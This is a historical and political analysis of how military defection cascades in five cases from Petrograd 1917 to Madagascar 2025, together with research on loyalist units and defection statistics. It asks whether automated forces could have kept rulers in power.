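Even if studies firmly established that desertion spreads, a ruler would need a very precise estimate of how much it spreads to decide how many machines to buy. In the balanced army, where each refusal led directly to an average of 0.95 more, ten initial refusals would grow to 200 in total, or about 69 if machines replaced a random tenth of the companies. If the average were 0.8, ten would grow to only 50, or about 36 with the machines. The machines would therefore prevent about 131 refusals in the first army and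 about 14 in the second, and no existing study of desertion could distinguish between the two armies.

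## Garrisons that changed sides within days, 1917 to 2025

Between 27 February and 1 March 1917, almost all of the 180,000 soldiers in Petrograd, then the Russian capital, joined a revolution. Armies also stopped protecting governments within days in Tehran in 1979, Bucharest in 1989 and Antananarivo in 2025. In Moscow in 1991, the army pulled out of a coup that the defence minister had helped to launch. All five events look like cascades, but machines would have helped a ruler most where units copied one another, and less where a general gave the order. Their value would also have depended on whether they had replaced the units that changed sides first, and whether they could have held the capital after the soldiers left.

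### Petrograd, February 1917

Strikes began on 23 February, by the calendar Russia then used, and had grown into a general strike by the 25th. The government's first line of defence was 12,000 police and Cossack cavalry, with the garrison behind them, according to a history republished by Brewminate. Soldiers were reluctant to clear demonstrators from the centre on the 25th. That evening Tsar Nicholas II, away at military headquarters, demanded complete order by the next day. The soldiers fired on Sunday the 26th. Taylor, in *The Army and the Revolution, 1917*, puts the dead at around 100 and judges that the government prevailed that day.

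The Volynsky regiment mutinied the next morning. A soldier who took part recalled that it immediately sent delegates to nearby companies. A company of 1,000 evacuated soldiers joined first, followed by a training company. The mutineers marched to the barracks of the Preobrazhensky and Lithuanian regiments, cheering and firing into the air. Men from both regiments then went with them to the Vyborg district, the centre of the workers' movement. According to Taylor, who takes his totals from the historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, more than 65,000 soldiers had mutinied by the end of the day and more than 170,000 by 1 March. The share in revolt rose from nothing to 36% in a day, and to 94% two days later.

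Of the five cases, this one comes closest to Granovetter's model. The mutineers' neighbours were the first to follow, after hearing from them directly. The regiments also shared a reason to refuse, since the tsar might order any of them to shoot at strikers again. But the shootings on the 26th were not enough by themselves, because the neighbouring companies were not yet in the street when the delegates reached them.

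The model still fits imperfectly, because the mutineers arrived armed and, according to one account, killed the commanders of the regiments they visited. A soldier in the Preobrazhensky barracks may have joined out of fear of the men at the gate, whatever his threshold. Such force would make a cascade harder to stop than the model implies, since each regiment that joined added to the pressure on the next.

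Senior officers did not start the revolt. Leon Trotsky, who led the Bolshevik seizure of power later that year, wrote in *The History of the Russian Revolution* that the garrison rose "not only without officers, but against them". Trotsky had political reasons to present the revolution as the work of ordinary soldiers, but Taylor's evidence from the generals' telegrams supports his account. On 27 and 28 February the chief of staff, General Alekseev, was hurrying reliable divisions from the front to join General Ivanov's expedition against the capital. Those orders are hard to reconcile with some historians' belief that the generals were plotting to remove the tsar.

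By the morning of 28 February, the war minister and the garrison commander had lost control of Petrograd, and Alekseev then changed his mind. At about 1 a.m. on 1 March he advised Ivanov to negotiate, because he had heard that politicians from the Duma, the Russian parliament, were restoring order. Ivanov reached the royal residences outside the city at nine that evening, and three hours later Tsar Nicholas told him to halt. On 2 March Alekseev asked the commanders of the fronts for their views. All endorsed abdication, because they wanted to keep the revolution away from the armies fighting Germany. Nicholas abdicated the same day.

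The number of refusals therefore determined who held the capital. The refusals also influenced the generals' decision about the tsar, but did not settle it. An army of millions was still obeying at the front, and Nicholas might have kept fighting if Alekseev had been more confident that it would go on obeying near Petrograd.

Even if the tsar had had machines to replace some of his soldiers, he would have struggled to choose which ones. In January 1917 the secret police warned in a report that only career officers would keep their oath during mass protests, but by then fewer than one officer in ten had been a regular before the war, so the warning applied to most of the army. The garrison's conduct was also a poor guide, because soldiers who had hesitated on 25 February opened fire on the 26th. A ruler reading the reports that night would have had little reason to single out the Volynsky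 regiment.

If the tsar had replaced a random tenth of the garrison with machines that could do the work of 18,000 soldiers, and the same share of the remaining humans had mutinied, the machines would have faced about 153,000 armed men as well as the strikers. The 12,000 police and Cossacks had been unable to contain the strikers even before any regiment mutinied. Machines of roughly a soldier's strength could not have controlled the city against that many opponents.

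Machines might still have held a few important buildings in Petrograd. Revolutionaries seized railway stations, so the tsar's train had to turn away from the capital. A Duma member named Bublikov took over the transport ministry and telegraphed every station that the Duma was in power and that the trains must keep running. His telegram helped to convince Alekseev that order was returning. If machines had guarded the ministry and the stations, Alekseev might have waited for Ivanov's divisions instead of calling them off. The divisions never reached the garrison, so it is unknown whether they would have fought it.

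### Tehran, February 1979

Iran's army collapsed after the shah's departure. He left the country on 16 January 1979 without abdicating, and his main opponent, Ayatollah Khomeini, returned from exile on 1 February, according to PBS (2010). The prime minister, Shapour Bakhtiar, inherited an army whose top officers had taken their orders directly from the shah. *How the Shah's Imperial Army Failed to Protect the Pahlavi Dynasty* argues that the army could no longer function effectively without him.

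The final crisis began at the Doshan Tappeh air base in eastern Tehran, with a skirmish involving airmen who supported Khomeini. The Imperial Guard, the shah's elite troops, went in to put down the revolt, which Time's *Aftermath of a conflict that looked like the start of civil war* describes as a rebellion by air force cadets. Histories of the revolution also give a large role to the *homafars*, the air force's technicians. Crowds of armed civilians blocked the guards, and by Sunday 11 February more than 200 people were dead.

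Accounts disagree about when the crisis started. A partisan pamphlet in the Encyclopedia of Anti-Revisionism On-Line puts the cadets' demonstration on the evening of Saturday the 10th, followed by a night of fighting. The crisis probably began earlier and lasted about two days. Time describes fighting through the weekend, and LobeLog's *Remembering Iran's Revolutionary Days* reports that Saturday's violence led the military governor to impose a curfew from 4:30 that afternoon.

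On Sunday morning the government was losing control of several parts of Tehran. The next day's Tehran newspapers, translated by Fire Next Time, reported that crowds had stormed an army weapons factory before noon and taken nearly 1,800 firearms. The crowds also captured four tanks and several police stations. At 11 a.m. fifty senior commanders declared the army neutral and ordered the troops back to barracks, and Bakhtiar resigned within hours.

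An order from above ended the crisis, and there is little sign that army units had been refusing orders one after another beforehand. The rebellion at the air base mattered mainly because civilians joined it and armed themselves. But the commanders gave their order during a battle that was going badly, and they said they wanted to prevent further bloodshed. The growing revolt in the streets probably did more to change their minds than the number of companies that had disobeyed.

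One of the fifty, General Badrei, had wept when he watched the shah's departure on television. According to LobeLog, papers allegedly found in his pocket later showed that he was planning a coup. If so, he signed a declaration he did not mean to honour. Singh's theory of coups predicts this behaviour, since a loyal officer may still join whatever the other officers seem to be doing. The army also announced its support for "the wishes of the people", which Time's *A Government Collapses* took to mean that the army could accept Khomeini's choice of prime minister.

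A government with machines available would probably have used them to replace the conscripts who faced crowds every day, rather than cadets and technicians at an air base. An automated force also needs more people like these cadets and technicians, because somebody has to keep the equipment working. In Tehran, automating the street patrols would therefore have left the first rebels in place and might have given them control over more of the force.

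Of the units in these cases, the Imperial Guard came closest to being one that never defects. It attacked when ordered, and LobeLog describes it as the only force still defiant after the other commanders had declared neutrality. Its obedience did not save the government. In the small-share argument, loyal troops stop a cascade by crushing the first unit to refuse. The Guard's attempt to do this in Tehran turned a skirmish into a battle, which drew in civilians and gave them a reason to look for weapons.

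A stronger machine force might have taken the base on the first night, before many civilians arrived, and other troops going home would not have affected it. But holding Tehran would still have required someone willing to keep giving orders. The shah was abroad, the generals had withdrawn and Bakhtiar resigned the same day, so the machines would have had no government left to defend.

### Romania, December 1989

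The Romanian army stopped suppressing protests in Timișoara, a provincial city, before it did so in the capital. The Timișoara protests were met with gunfire in mid-December 1989. According to a document collection from the Wilson Center, the army was unwilling to cause massive casualties there while the dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, was abroad. On 20 December it went back to barracks, and the demonstrators declared the city liberated. Ceaușescu returned from Iran that day.

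Ceaușescu's forces were still killing people in Bucharest on the night of 21 December 1989. The Archive of the Romanian Revolution of December 1989 (2010) counts at least 50 demonstrators dead, almost 500 injured and as many as 1,200 in jail. On the morning of the 22nd, the defence minister, Vasile Milea, died of a gunshot wound. Wikipedia's *Vasile Milea* reports that the rank and file then went over to the revolution almost en masse. Ceaușescu fled the capital the same day.

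An official investigation concluded in 2005 that Milea shot himself, perhaps intending only a wound that would get him relieved of his post. Some of his relatives say Ceaușescu had him killed. The soldiers' reaction depended on what they believed that morning, so a rumour of murder would have been enough to influence them. Milea was already in disfavour for sending troops to Timișoara without ammunition. Soldiers who thought he had been killed for that would have concluded that the head of the army opposed the shooting and that Ceaușescu was turning on his own commanders.

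Each barracks could have reacted to the news of Milea's death independently, like the people in Weber's example who all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain. A very fast cascade, in which the news led a few units to change sides and the rest followed them, could have looked the same. To tell the two apart, historians would need to know when each barracks heard the news and when it changed sides.

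The best-known order to stop came on television, when General Ștefan Gușă, the chief of Romania's general staff, had an announcement read out that sent all units back to barracks and forbade them to fire on civilians. Google Arts & Culture's *The National Television Tower during the Romanian Revolution* places the generals' appearances in the power vacuum after the regime's overthrow, and says that some of the people who appeared hoped to "wash away their sins". The broadcast may have kept hesitant units in barracks, but it is a poor marker of when the army changed sides because the regime had already fallen.

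Replacing the least reliable companies with machines would not have addressed the main source of trouble, the defence minister. A minister who sends soldiers out without ammunition can also send out machines without it, or keep them in their depots. The first units to withdraw were also in Timișoara, at the other end of the country from Bucharest. Machines in their place might have kept Timișoara under control, but they would not have directly guarded Bucharest.

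In Timișoara the army's difficulty was that its soldiers were reluctant to kill, and armed machines would have removed that difficulty. But killing did not end the protests in Bucharest, where crowds returned the morning after at least 50 people had died. If machines had killed several hundred people in Timișoara, the news would have reached Bucharest's garrison as well as its citizens. Machines could have held the capital only if there had been enough of them to do it without that garrison, and if they had been under Ceaușescu's direct command instead of Milea's.

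### Moscow, August 1991

On 19 August 1991 a committee that included the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the head of the KGB security service, Vladimir Kryuchkov, declared a state of emergency. The plotters were holding the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, at his holiday home in Crimea, and they needed soldiers in Moscow to take power from him. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, resisted from its parliament building, known as the White House.

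At first the army obeyed Yazov. No general refused to deploy troops, and tanks from two divisions rolled into the city, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995). Yeltsin climbed onto one of the tanks and denounced the coup, and foreign broadcasters showed the pictures worldwide. His vice-president persuaded a major named Yevdokimov to join the defenders, and six of the major's ten tanks moved to the White House. The institute concludes that only a few troops changed sides, although the defenders claimed that many had.

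The rest neither refused nor attacked. Yeltsin's foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, left the building around midnight and saw soldiers sitting on their tanks with young civilians, sharing sandwiches and singing pop songs. *The Firebird* (Kozyrev, 2019) describes them as waiting for orders that would explain why they were there. Nobody knows how many would have obeyed an order to storm the building. In a threshold model, these crews would count as loyal, although some had probably already decided not to shoot.

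Their commanders were hedging. Pavel Grachev, who led the airborne troops, sent a battalion to the White House and let both sides believe it was there to support them. *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* (2011), a Moscow Times opinion article, says the plotters heard that the paratroopers had established control there, while Yeltsin heard that they had come to protect him. By Grachev's account, he and his deputies refused an order to arrest Yeltsin that evening. He then telephoned the commander of Alpha, the KGB's special forces unit, who agreed not to carry out the order either.

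Grachev's account should be read with some caution, because he later became Yeltsin's defence minister. At midday on the 20th, after the refusal he described, he attended a meeting to plan an assault on the White House. He testified that he thought the plan dubious but "kept my opinion to myself", and another general at the meeting confirmed that nobody refused. Grachev was probably willing to refuse in private and comply in front of his superiors until he could see which side would win.

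The special forces may have refused more openly. Yeltsin said in an interview that superiors bullied about 20 commanders on the night of the 20th and threatened them with court martial and execution, but that Alpha's officers still would not attack (Deseret News' *KGB Troops Rebuffed Plotters*). Within days two other versions were circulating, both reported in Time's *Postmortem Anatomy of A Coup*. In one, the near-defection of Grachev's deputy, Alexander Lebed, derailed the assault. In the other, Grachev and the air force chief, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, flatly refused to order it. All these stories made the people who told them look good, and they could all be partly true.

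During the night of 20 August, one of Yazov's deputies reported how large the crowds around the White House were, and Yazov himself decided, on Shaposhnikov's advice, to halt the troops. At about nine the next morning, the leaders of the defence ministry ordered a withdrawal from Moscow. Foye (1991), in *Leading Plotters in the Armed Forces*, takes this time from a deputy minister who was trying to protect the army's reputation and insisted that the order came before it was clear the coup would fail.

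Historians still disagree about what Yazov feared. Orbach argues that he feared his troops would disobey. The institute thinks he feared mass bloodshed and perhaps civil war, and it denies that defections to Yeltsin deterred him. The two fears are hard to separate, since a massacre would have been the most likely cause of a split in the army. Both explanations give a small role to refusals that had already happened. Six tanks changing sides did not stop the coup, and the troops both entered and left the city on orders.

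To prevent this outcome by automation, the plotters would have had to replace the airborne troops and Alpha, elite units that most rulers would suspect last. The officers in these units also had a reason to hold back. In 1989 the army had broken up a demonstration in Tbilisi on the Kremlin's orders, and politicians had then blamed the general in charge for the deaths. In 1991 the plotters would not put their orders in writing. Machines might have made it harder for them to avoid responsibility, because a system that acts only on recorded commands leaves evidence of who gave them.

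Machines could probably have taken the White House in Moscow in 1991. The plan was for paratroopers to open corridors through the crowd and storm the entrances, after which Alpha would search the building room by room. Troops loyal to Yeltsin successfully carried out a similar plan in October 1993, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow in 1991, Grozny in 1995*. The defenders' tactics in 1991 relied on the attackers being human. Their organisers told them to stop the paratroopers with friendly embraces, and young people sat on the hatches of the armoured vehicles. Embraces would not have stopped an uncrewed vehicle, and its owner might have cared less about the people sitting on it. But Yazov would still have had to give the order, and he would have been just as afraid of a civil war with a force of machines.

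### Madagascar, October 2025

The most recent change of sides, in Madagascar in 2025, took a day. Africanews' *How events unfolded in Madagascar* (2025) dates the first protests to 25 September, when thousands of young people demonstrated against water and power cuts and security forces used tear gas and rubber bullets. President Andry Rajoelina dismissed the government four days later, but the protests continued. By 11 October at least 22 people had died, according to United Nations figures that Rajoelina disputed.

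On 11 October 2025, soldiers from the CAPSAT unit left their barracks on the edge of Madagascar's capital, Antananarivo. They called on the rest of the security forces to "refuse orders to shoot", clashed with gendarmes (militarised police) and drove into the centre, where the crowd cheered them, DW reported. Their leader, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, had made the appeal that morning in a video that spread widely (allAfrica's *Un an après, le basculement du 11 octobre 2025* (2026)).

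CAPSAT claimed control of all the armed forces in another video early the next day. African Insider reported that the unit installed a new military chief. Rajoelina denounced an illegal attempt to seize power. He left the country that Sunday after army units defected, according to Reuters' *Madagascar's President Has Left Country after Gen Z Protests, Officials Say* (2025). On the 14th, parliament voted to impeach him, and Randrianirina announced on national radio, "We have taken the power" (DW, 2025). The military then made Randrianirina president.

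No published study seems to have established which units followed CAPSAT, or in what order. The video reached soldiers across the country directly, so the spread was more like that of a national broadcast than one that moves from garrison to garrison along a road. The appeal came from an officer, Randrianirina, and not from the ranks. He had no authority over other units on the 11th, so his appeal was a refusal they could copy. The encyclopedia entry *2025 Malagasy coup d'état* reports that by the 12th he was claiming the right to give them orders, and that the civilian authorities accepted his choice of military chief. Units that stayed in barracks after that may have been copying CAPSAT or obeying the new chief.

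It is also unclear how much of this was a refusal to shoot and how much was a coup. The colonel became president as a result, and a year later the transition he led had not delivered the political renewal it promised (allAfrica's *A Year After Madagascar's Gen Z Protests and Rajoelina's Ouster* (2026)). Other officers may have stepped aside because they did not want to fight protesters, did not want to fight CAPSAT, or expected the colonel to win.

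Rajoelina had better warning than any of the other rulers, because CAPSAT had played a major role in the 2009 coup that first brought him to power. That record should have put it at the top of any list of units to replace, but its job description might have kept it off the list. AFP's *Madagascar army unit claims control, president says power-grab underway* (2025) describes it as a contingent of administrative and technical officers. As with the airmen in Tehran, a ruler who bought robots for the streets would probably have needed more officers of this kind to maintain them, and could not easily have replaced those officers with robots.

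A small automated force might have helped Rajoelina more than the other rulers. A single unit moved first, the capital fell with little resistance, and he left within about a day. Machines that could keep CAPSAT's vehicles out of the centre would have given him time, and a longer standoff might have shown other officers that he could survive. But if the machines took orders from the chief of the armed forces, CAPSAT's nominee would have controlled them by Sunday. They would have protected Rajoelina only if they took orders from him personally and someone loyal to him kept them running.

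### The cases compared

The times in the table run from the first open refusal to when the ruler or the plotters lost the army or the capital. The last two columns are inferences about hypothetical forces.

| Case | Who moved first | What drove events | Time taken | Would a ruler have replaced the first movers? | Could machines have held the capital? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrograd, 1917 | Volynsky regiment | Refusals spread between regiments, then the generals abandoned the tsar | 1 day for the city, 3 for the tsar | Only by luck | A tenth of the garrison could not, but might have held stations and ministries |
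| Tehran, 1979 | Air force cadets and technicians | An armed uprising, then an order from the commanders | About 2 days | Unlikely | Perhaps, but no leader remained to command them |
| Romania, 1989 | Army in Timișoara | News of the minister's death | 2 days | Perhaps in Timișoara, but not the minister | Only a large force outside the ministry's control |
| Moscow, 1991 | One tank unit, then elite commanders | The defence minister's order | About 2 days | No, they were among the most trusted | Probably, if Yazov had given the order |
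| Madagascar, 2025 | CAPSAT | One colonel's public appeal, then his control of the command | 1 day | Yes on its record, no on its function | Perhaps, if they obeyed the president alone |

Only Petrograd clearly supports the idea that refusals spread from one unit to the next, and its garrison was so large that the soldiers would have far outnumbered a small automated share. In the other four cities, automation would have affected the outcome only if it had changed the decision of a minister, a general or a colonel, or if the machines had taken orders from someone else.

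If part of these forces had been automated, a technicians' strike might have taken effect too slowly to matter in Antananarivo. But if the machines' operators had stopped work on the first day, none of these rulers would have had time to train replacements.

All five cases are famous because somebody lost power, so they cannot show how often a first refusal fails to spread. A list of collapses will always make refusal look more dangerous than it is. Croissant and colleagues' 40 endgames are a better sample because they include rulers who survived. But those cases begin when a ruler turns to the army against a mass movement, so they leave out most of the companies that refused an order without others following.

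Russia had many such refusals in 1905 and 1906, but Nicholas II stayed on the throne until 1917 without any automated forces. *Mutiny amid Repression* describes how soldiers mutinied in late 1905, during an earlier revolution, and again on about the same scale in the summer of 1906. Even the Don Cossacks, on whom the government relied to put down unrest, became unreliable. One of their regiments stopped the train taking it north and plundered the countryside for two days. Such behaviour so alarmed the war ministry that it decided not to mobilise another seventeen Cossack regiments, though it later called up three of them.

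Failed refusals can also easily go unrecorded. A Russian commander whose unit mutinied could face a court martial and dismissal, so many commanders gave in to the mutineers' demands, ignored the trouble or reported it as a misunderstanding. Suppose that 200 units refuse orders and that ten of these refusals, or 5%, each bring down a ruler. If historians learn of all ten but only 19 of the other 190, about a third of the refusals they know of will have brought down a ruler. A ruler who relied on their work would overestimate the danger of a first refusal almost sevenfold, and so also the value of machines that might stop one.

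## What loyalist and ethnically stacked units did in past uprisings

Rulers have long tried to build units that would stay loyal whatever the rest of the force did. They recruited guards from their own family, tribe or religious group and gave them better pay and weapons than other soldiers. If such a unit works as intended, it has the same defection threshold as an obedient machine, 100%, so its conduct in past uprisings is the closest thing to evidence about the effects of automating part of a force. Iran's Imperial Guard stayed loyal in 1979, but the government still fell. In Syria, loyalists helped keep a ruler in power for thirteen years, then stopped fighting within two weeks.

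### How rulers make a unit loyal

Ethnic stacking means filling a force, or its key posts, with members of the ruler's own group. A shared religion or tribe does not make soldiers obedient by itself. Chin, Song and Wright (2022), in *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships*, trace loyalty to what soldiers expect to happen to them if the ruler falls. A career officer may keep his post under the next government, but a guard who owes his post to his family name will probably lose it, and may also face a trial or revenge if he has shot protesters.

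After the Gulf War of 1991, when Shia and Kurdish rebels threatened his government in Iraq, Saddam Hussein created a Special Republican Guard under his younger son and filled it with Sunnis, men from loyal tribes and relatives from Tikrit. These soldiers had little in common with the rebels and a great deal to lose if the rebels won. Mainly Sunni forces defended the government through repeated uprisings in the 1990s, and it fell only to the American invasion of 2003. The Americans then purged officers who belonged to Saddam's party and disbanded the army, so the guards had been right to think they would lose if the government fell.

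Money alone binds soldiers to a ruler less firmly than membership of a favoured ethnic group does. In *Loyalty Strategies and Military Defection in Rebellion* (2010), McLauchlin contrasts rewarding individual soldiers with favouring an ethnic group. Soldiers who obey for the rewards have to keep judging whether the ruler will last, so when a rebellion looks strong, they can defect and cause the collapse they expect. Under ethnic preference, soldiers know in advance which side will treat them as friends. If the excluded group rebels, soldiers from that group may defect, but those from the favoured group have good reason to stay.

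Individual rewards leave many units with middling thresholds, so a cascade can reach them. Ethnic preference pushes the thresholds of favoured units towards 100% and those of excluded units towards zero. McLauchlin illustrates the argument with rebellions in Syria, Jordan and Iran, but these are too few to measure how often it holds.

Loyalists may be poor soldiers, because the ruler did not choose them for their skill. Chin and colleagues think this matters little against an unarmed crowd. They quote a mercenary who served under one of Muammar Gaddafi's sons in Libya in 2011. He said his unit would kill three or four people at the front of a crowd in Tripoli, and everyone else would run away. Skill matters much more against armed rebels, and the protests in both Libya and Syria turned into wars.

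### Bahrain and Syria in 2011

Bahrain's royal family is Sunni and most of its subjects are Shia, but it recruits soldiers and police overwhelmingly from Sunnis, many of them foreigners. Nepstad describes how its troops remained loyal when mass protests began in February 2011, whereas Egypt's military sided with the protesters and Syria's split. Saudi-led forces also arrived in March to help the king, and every soldier could see that powerful neighbours did not want the monarchy to fall, so it is unclear whether stacking alone would have kept the troops loyal. Bahrain is also a poor guide to forces in which only a small share is loyal, because the royal family had stacked nearly the whole force and there were few excluded soldiers to defect.

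Syria is a better guide, because its loyalists served beside a much larger conscript army. By 2014, President Bashar al-Assad's government was relying on the Republican Guard, the Special Forces and the 3rd and 4th Armoured Divisions, according to Gaub's *Syria's Military* (2014). These units reportedly had 50,000 troops, and Gaub presumed that 50% to 80% of them were Alawites, the minority to which Assad's family belongs.

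If these units were about the same size when the uprising began, their share of the army rose from about 17% in the spring of 2011 to 42% three years later, as desertion and combat deaths shrank the rest. They did not prevent those losses, but with air power and foreign militias they were enough to keep Assad in office.

The Syrian government also limited the damage unreliable units could do by disbanding several weak brigades and locking down the units it considered vulnerable. It lost their help, but deserting officers did not take their units with them. The Belfer Center points out that in Yemen, by contrast, entire units defected, which hastened the government's collapse. Gaub thought that desertion had even made the Syrian army more cohesive, because the most committed soldiers stayed.

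Gaub also warned against explaining all this by religion. Assad's father had imprisoned and executed Alawite officers he distrusted, and the government tied officers of every background to the president personally. It also appointed Sunni chiefs of staff, partly to make it less obvious how many officers were Alawite.

### Libya in 2011

Gaddafi's army collapsed much faster than Syria's. According to *Coup-proofing and Desertion*, a Leiden University thesis, 8,000 Libyan soldiers defected in the first month, mainly in the east, where the uprising was centred. By June only 10,000 to 20,000 of more than 50,000 soldiers remained, a loss of between 60% and 80% in about four months. Syria's army took three years to lose 59%. Gaub attributes the difference in outcome to how soldiers defected, since whole units broke away in Libya. An eastern garrison surrounded by a successful uprising also had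 less to fear from loyalists in Tripoli than one near the capital would have had.

Some of Gaddafi's loyalists kept shooting, as the mercenary's story shows. But the government was soon fighting rebels who had the army's weapons and NATO air support, and it lost Tripoli in August. The case is weak evidence that loyalists change sides, but better evidence that they can obey every order and still be too few once the rest of the army defects with its weapons.

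### Why Syria's loyalists stopped fighting in 2024

On 27 November 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham launched an offensive towards Aleppo, Syria's second city. Assad had fled the country by 8 December. New Lines Magazine's *The Disintegration of Assad's Army*, which draws on interviews with officers and soldiers, puts the attackers at 20,000 to 30,000 and the army at no fewer than 60,000.

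Much of the Syrian army had left before the government fell. A soldier in the Republican Guard's 101st Brigade said that anyone who took leave never came back. The brigade had shrunk from about a thousand people to fewer than half that by September. More than 30,000 young Alawite men had evaded conscription by the time the government fell, and soldiers' last pay was worth little more than $20. A conscript near Idlib told Reuters that his outpost had three soldiers instead of nine because others had bribed their officers to let them stay away (*How Assad's army collapsed in Syria*, Citizen Digital).

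Sayigh (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Military Fall* that Assad had broken an unwritten agreement with the Alawites. Tens of thousands of them had died defending him, while inflation destroyed the value of their army and government pay. Stacking the army with Alawites had tied the soldiers' fate to Assad's, and many of them had become poor. Recruiting so heavily from one community also left the army exposed to whatever happened there.

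Poverty does not explain why the best units made no stand at Damascus. Sayigh thinks the senior commanders may have given up when they sensed that Assad could no longer bring in foreign help. Russia was fighting in Ukraine, and Israel had weakened Iran and Hezbollah. The commanders first tried to form new defensive lines and then became completely passive.

Interviews in New Lines Magazine support the explanation that command failed. At an air base east of Aleppo, more than 6,000 troops waited for orders to form a new line. The order came, but their commander was missing and communications had broken down, so the soldiers scattered. Near Hama, some commanders were ordered to withdraw while another was told to hold his ground, and two groups of battalions briefly fought each other. Machines would have been no more useful than the soldiers at the air base without someone to direct them.

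The Syrian army's collapse also showed signs of a cascade. On the first morning, news that a strategic hill had fallen set off rumours of a full-scale offensive, and many troops left their positions as rebel drones appeared. The high command threatened to punish anyone who didn't fight, but Reuters' *How Assad’s army collapsed in Syria* reports that more and more soldiers and officers deserted.

These accounts should be treated with some caution. New Lines Magazine's main witness is an Alawite officer who was waiting for "reconciliation" with the new government and had a strong motive to blame his superiors. The soldiers also disagreed about the rebels' drones. One senior officer said the drones had "burned us down", while a lieutenant said his men were shooting the small ones down with rifles. The departure of allies also affected some places more than others. A conscript in northern Latakia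 said nothing changed on his front after Hezbollah's fighters left in September.

Later research lists much the same causes without establishing which was enough on its own. Niakooee and Mousavi Kordmiri (2025) blame falling support even among minorities, the erosion of the army and a shift in the regional and international balance. Belhadj Klaz argues that the government's security system collapsed and that the rebels did not really topple it. The 101st Brigade's losses came before the offensive, so low pay and neglect had weakened at least one elite unit before any rumour reached it. But low pay and neglect can't explain the timing, since soldiers had been poor for years.

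### Iran in 2026

Iran's security forces have so far stayed loyal under heavier pressure. Protests over the cost of living began on 28 December 2025 and soon turned against the government. Iran normally sends police special units and the Basij, a paramilitary force under the Revolutionary Guards, to suppress protests, according to RSIS (2026). On 8 January the authorities cut the internet and telephone lines. The *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* records much smaller crowds between 11 and 13 January.

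The killing of protesters in Iran did not visibly divide the security forces. RAND's *Protests in Iran* (2026) gives estimates of about 3,000 protesters and nearly 150 government personnel dead, and RUSI's *Is Iran at a Tipping Point?* cites a report that 16,500 people were feared dead. RUSI found few credible signs of high-level defection. It also found little evidence that the government had needed its elite Guard units. Using them on a large scale might have indicated that other units were refusing orders. The regular army stood with the government, which RUSI says it had never done during earlier street protests.

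Some individuals did refuse. In a story from the news agency The Media Line, republished by The Jerusalem Post, a member of the Revolutionary Guards said through an intermediary that he had stopped reporting for work on 8 January and had severe depression. Vilches Arguello, in *Iran Regime Defections Mount Amid Crackdown, Trump Threat*, relays an Israeli television report that hundreds of junior and mid-level officers had defected. That figure is unconfirmed and comes from a country hostile to Iran. Because communications were cut, a company of troops could also have refused orders without the outside world hearing of it.

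Iran's government reportedly also brought in loyalists from abroad. Long War Journal's *Tehran regime fears defections as Iran’s nationwide movement defies containment* (2026) reports more than 800 fighters from Hezbollah and Iraqi militias. Like machines, they were unlikely to have family ties to the crowd. The government may have used them because it doubted its own men, or only because it had too few.

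War with the United States and Israel followed. Six months into it, *6 months on, Iran's leaders are defying the US* (Arab News, 2026) described a leadership that had united around generals and clerics and was determined to prevent unrest. *The Militant Republic of Iran* (Sleiman, 2026) reported that the supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, had appointed more hardline commanders in early August. This is good evidence of unity at the top but not of loyalty in the rank and file, since Syria's commanders also looked united for most of their war.

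### What the statistics show

Cross-country studies mostly cover counterbalancing, the use of separate armed forces to check one another. Dahl's *Military Defection* (2016) found that security forces were more likely to defect where the ruler had used a broad set of measures against coups. According to Dworschak, her explanation is that separate commands breed grievances and make soldiers harder to monitor.

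Lutscher (2016), in *The More Fragmented the Better?*, used data on nonviolent uprisings from 1975 to 2006 and found that defection was least likely with about two effective armed organisations and more likely with either one or many. With two, each can deter the other from changing sides. With more, this deterrence weakens, and some of them join the protesters.

Dworschak thinks the reason for dividing a force matters more than the number of parts. A ruler may create a second force to watch the army, or may create riot police because they handle crowds better than soldiers do. He calls creating such specialists "differentiation" and expects them to stay loyal because they are better equipped and more confident of winning. He tested this on 928 campaign-years (years in which a campaign was challenging a government) from 144 campaigns in 91 countries between 1981 and 2006.

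His index is twice the square root of the number of ground forces plus the sum of their squared shares of personnel. A single army scores 3. Five forces score about 5 if the largest has 70% of the personnel and the others share the rest equally. In an otherwise average country with very low coup risk, raising the score from 3 to 5 reduces the predicted chance of defection in a campaign-year from 76% to 14%.

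This drop depends heavily on coup risk. His coefficients imply that each extra point on the index cuts the odds of defection by about three quarters where coup risk is very low and by about half where it is at the median. Where coup risk is very high, an extra point nearly triples the odds, though the model gives only an 83% probability that it raises them at all.

Forces defected in only 22% of the campaign-years with a known outcome, so the 76% figure describes an unusual country. The outcome was missing for 336 of the 928 campaign-years. Dworschak's model estimated the missing outcomes, and his results held up when he left those cases out. He also acknowledges that controlling for other national characteristics is a weak way to establish causes. For example, rulers who distrust their armies are more likely to divide them, and their distrust may be justified.

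If machines had the same effect as specialised human police, a machine force with 10% of the personnel would raise a single army's score from 3 to about 3.65. At very low coup risk, the predicted chance of defection would fall from 76% to about 55%. That would help a ruler, but defection would still be more likely than not.

Tunisia illustrates how specialized riot police might help prevent defections. Under President Bourguiba, the well-funded army disliked being sent against rioters in 1978 and 1984 but obeyed, and separate police forces did most of the riot control. His successor, Ben Ali, kept the army small and underfunded. Dworschak writes that the units that defected first in 2011 were those with the least training and equipment for facing large protests. Machines that cleared the streets well could spare soldiers from facing such protests unprepared.

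Allen, who studied Sudan, reviews qualitative and quantitative evidence that ethnic stacking makes security forces more likely to side with the government against protesters, but also provokes instability and violence. In Sudan, stacking the senior ranks appeared to make the whole security apparatus more loyal, but the army still removed President Bashir in 2019. *Ethnic stacking keeps dictators in power*, from the University of St Andrews, reports a link between stacking and longer rule in Africa, though part of the link may arise because rulers who last longer have more time to appoint their relatives.

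Morency-Laflamme compares stacking and counterbalancing in Benin and Togo. Stacking creates a core of soldiers with a stake in the regime, while counterbalancing leaves neglected soldiers free to ally with the opposition. Most rulers who fear a coup use some of both, so the effects are hard to separate in larger samples.

### The cost of favouring some soldiers

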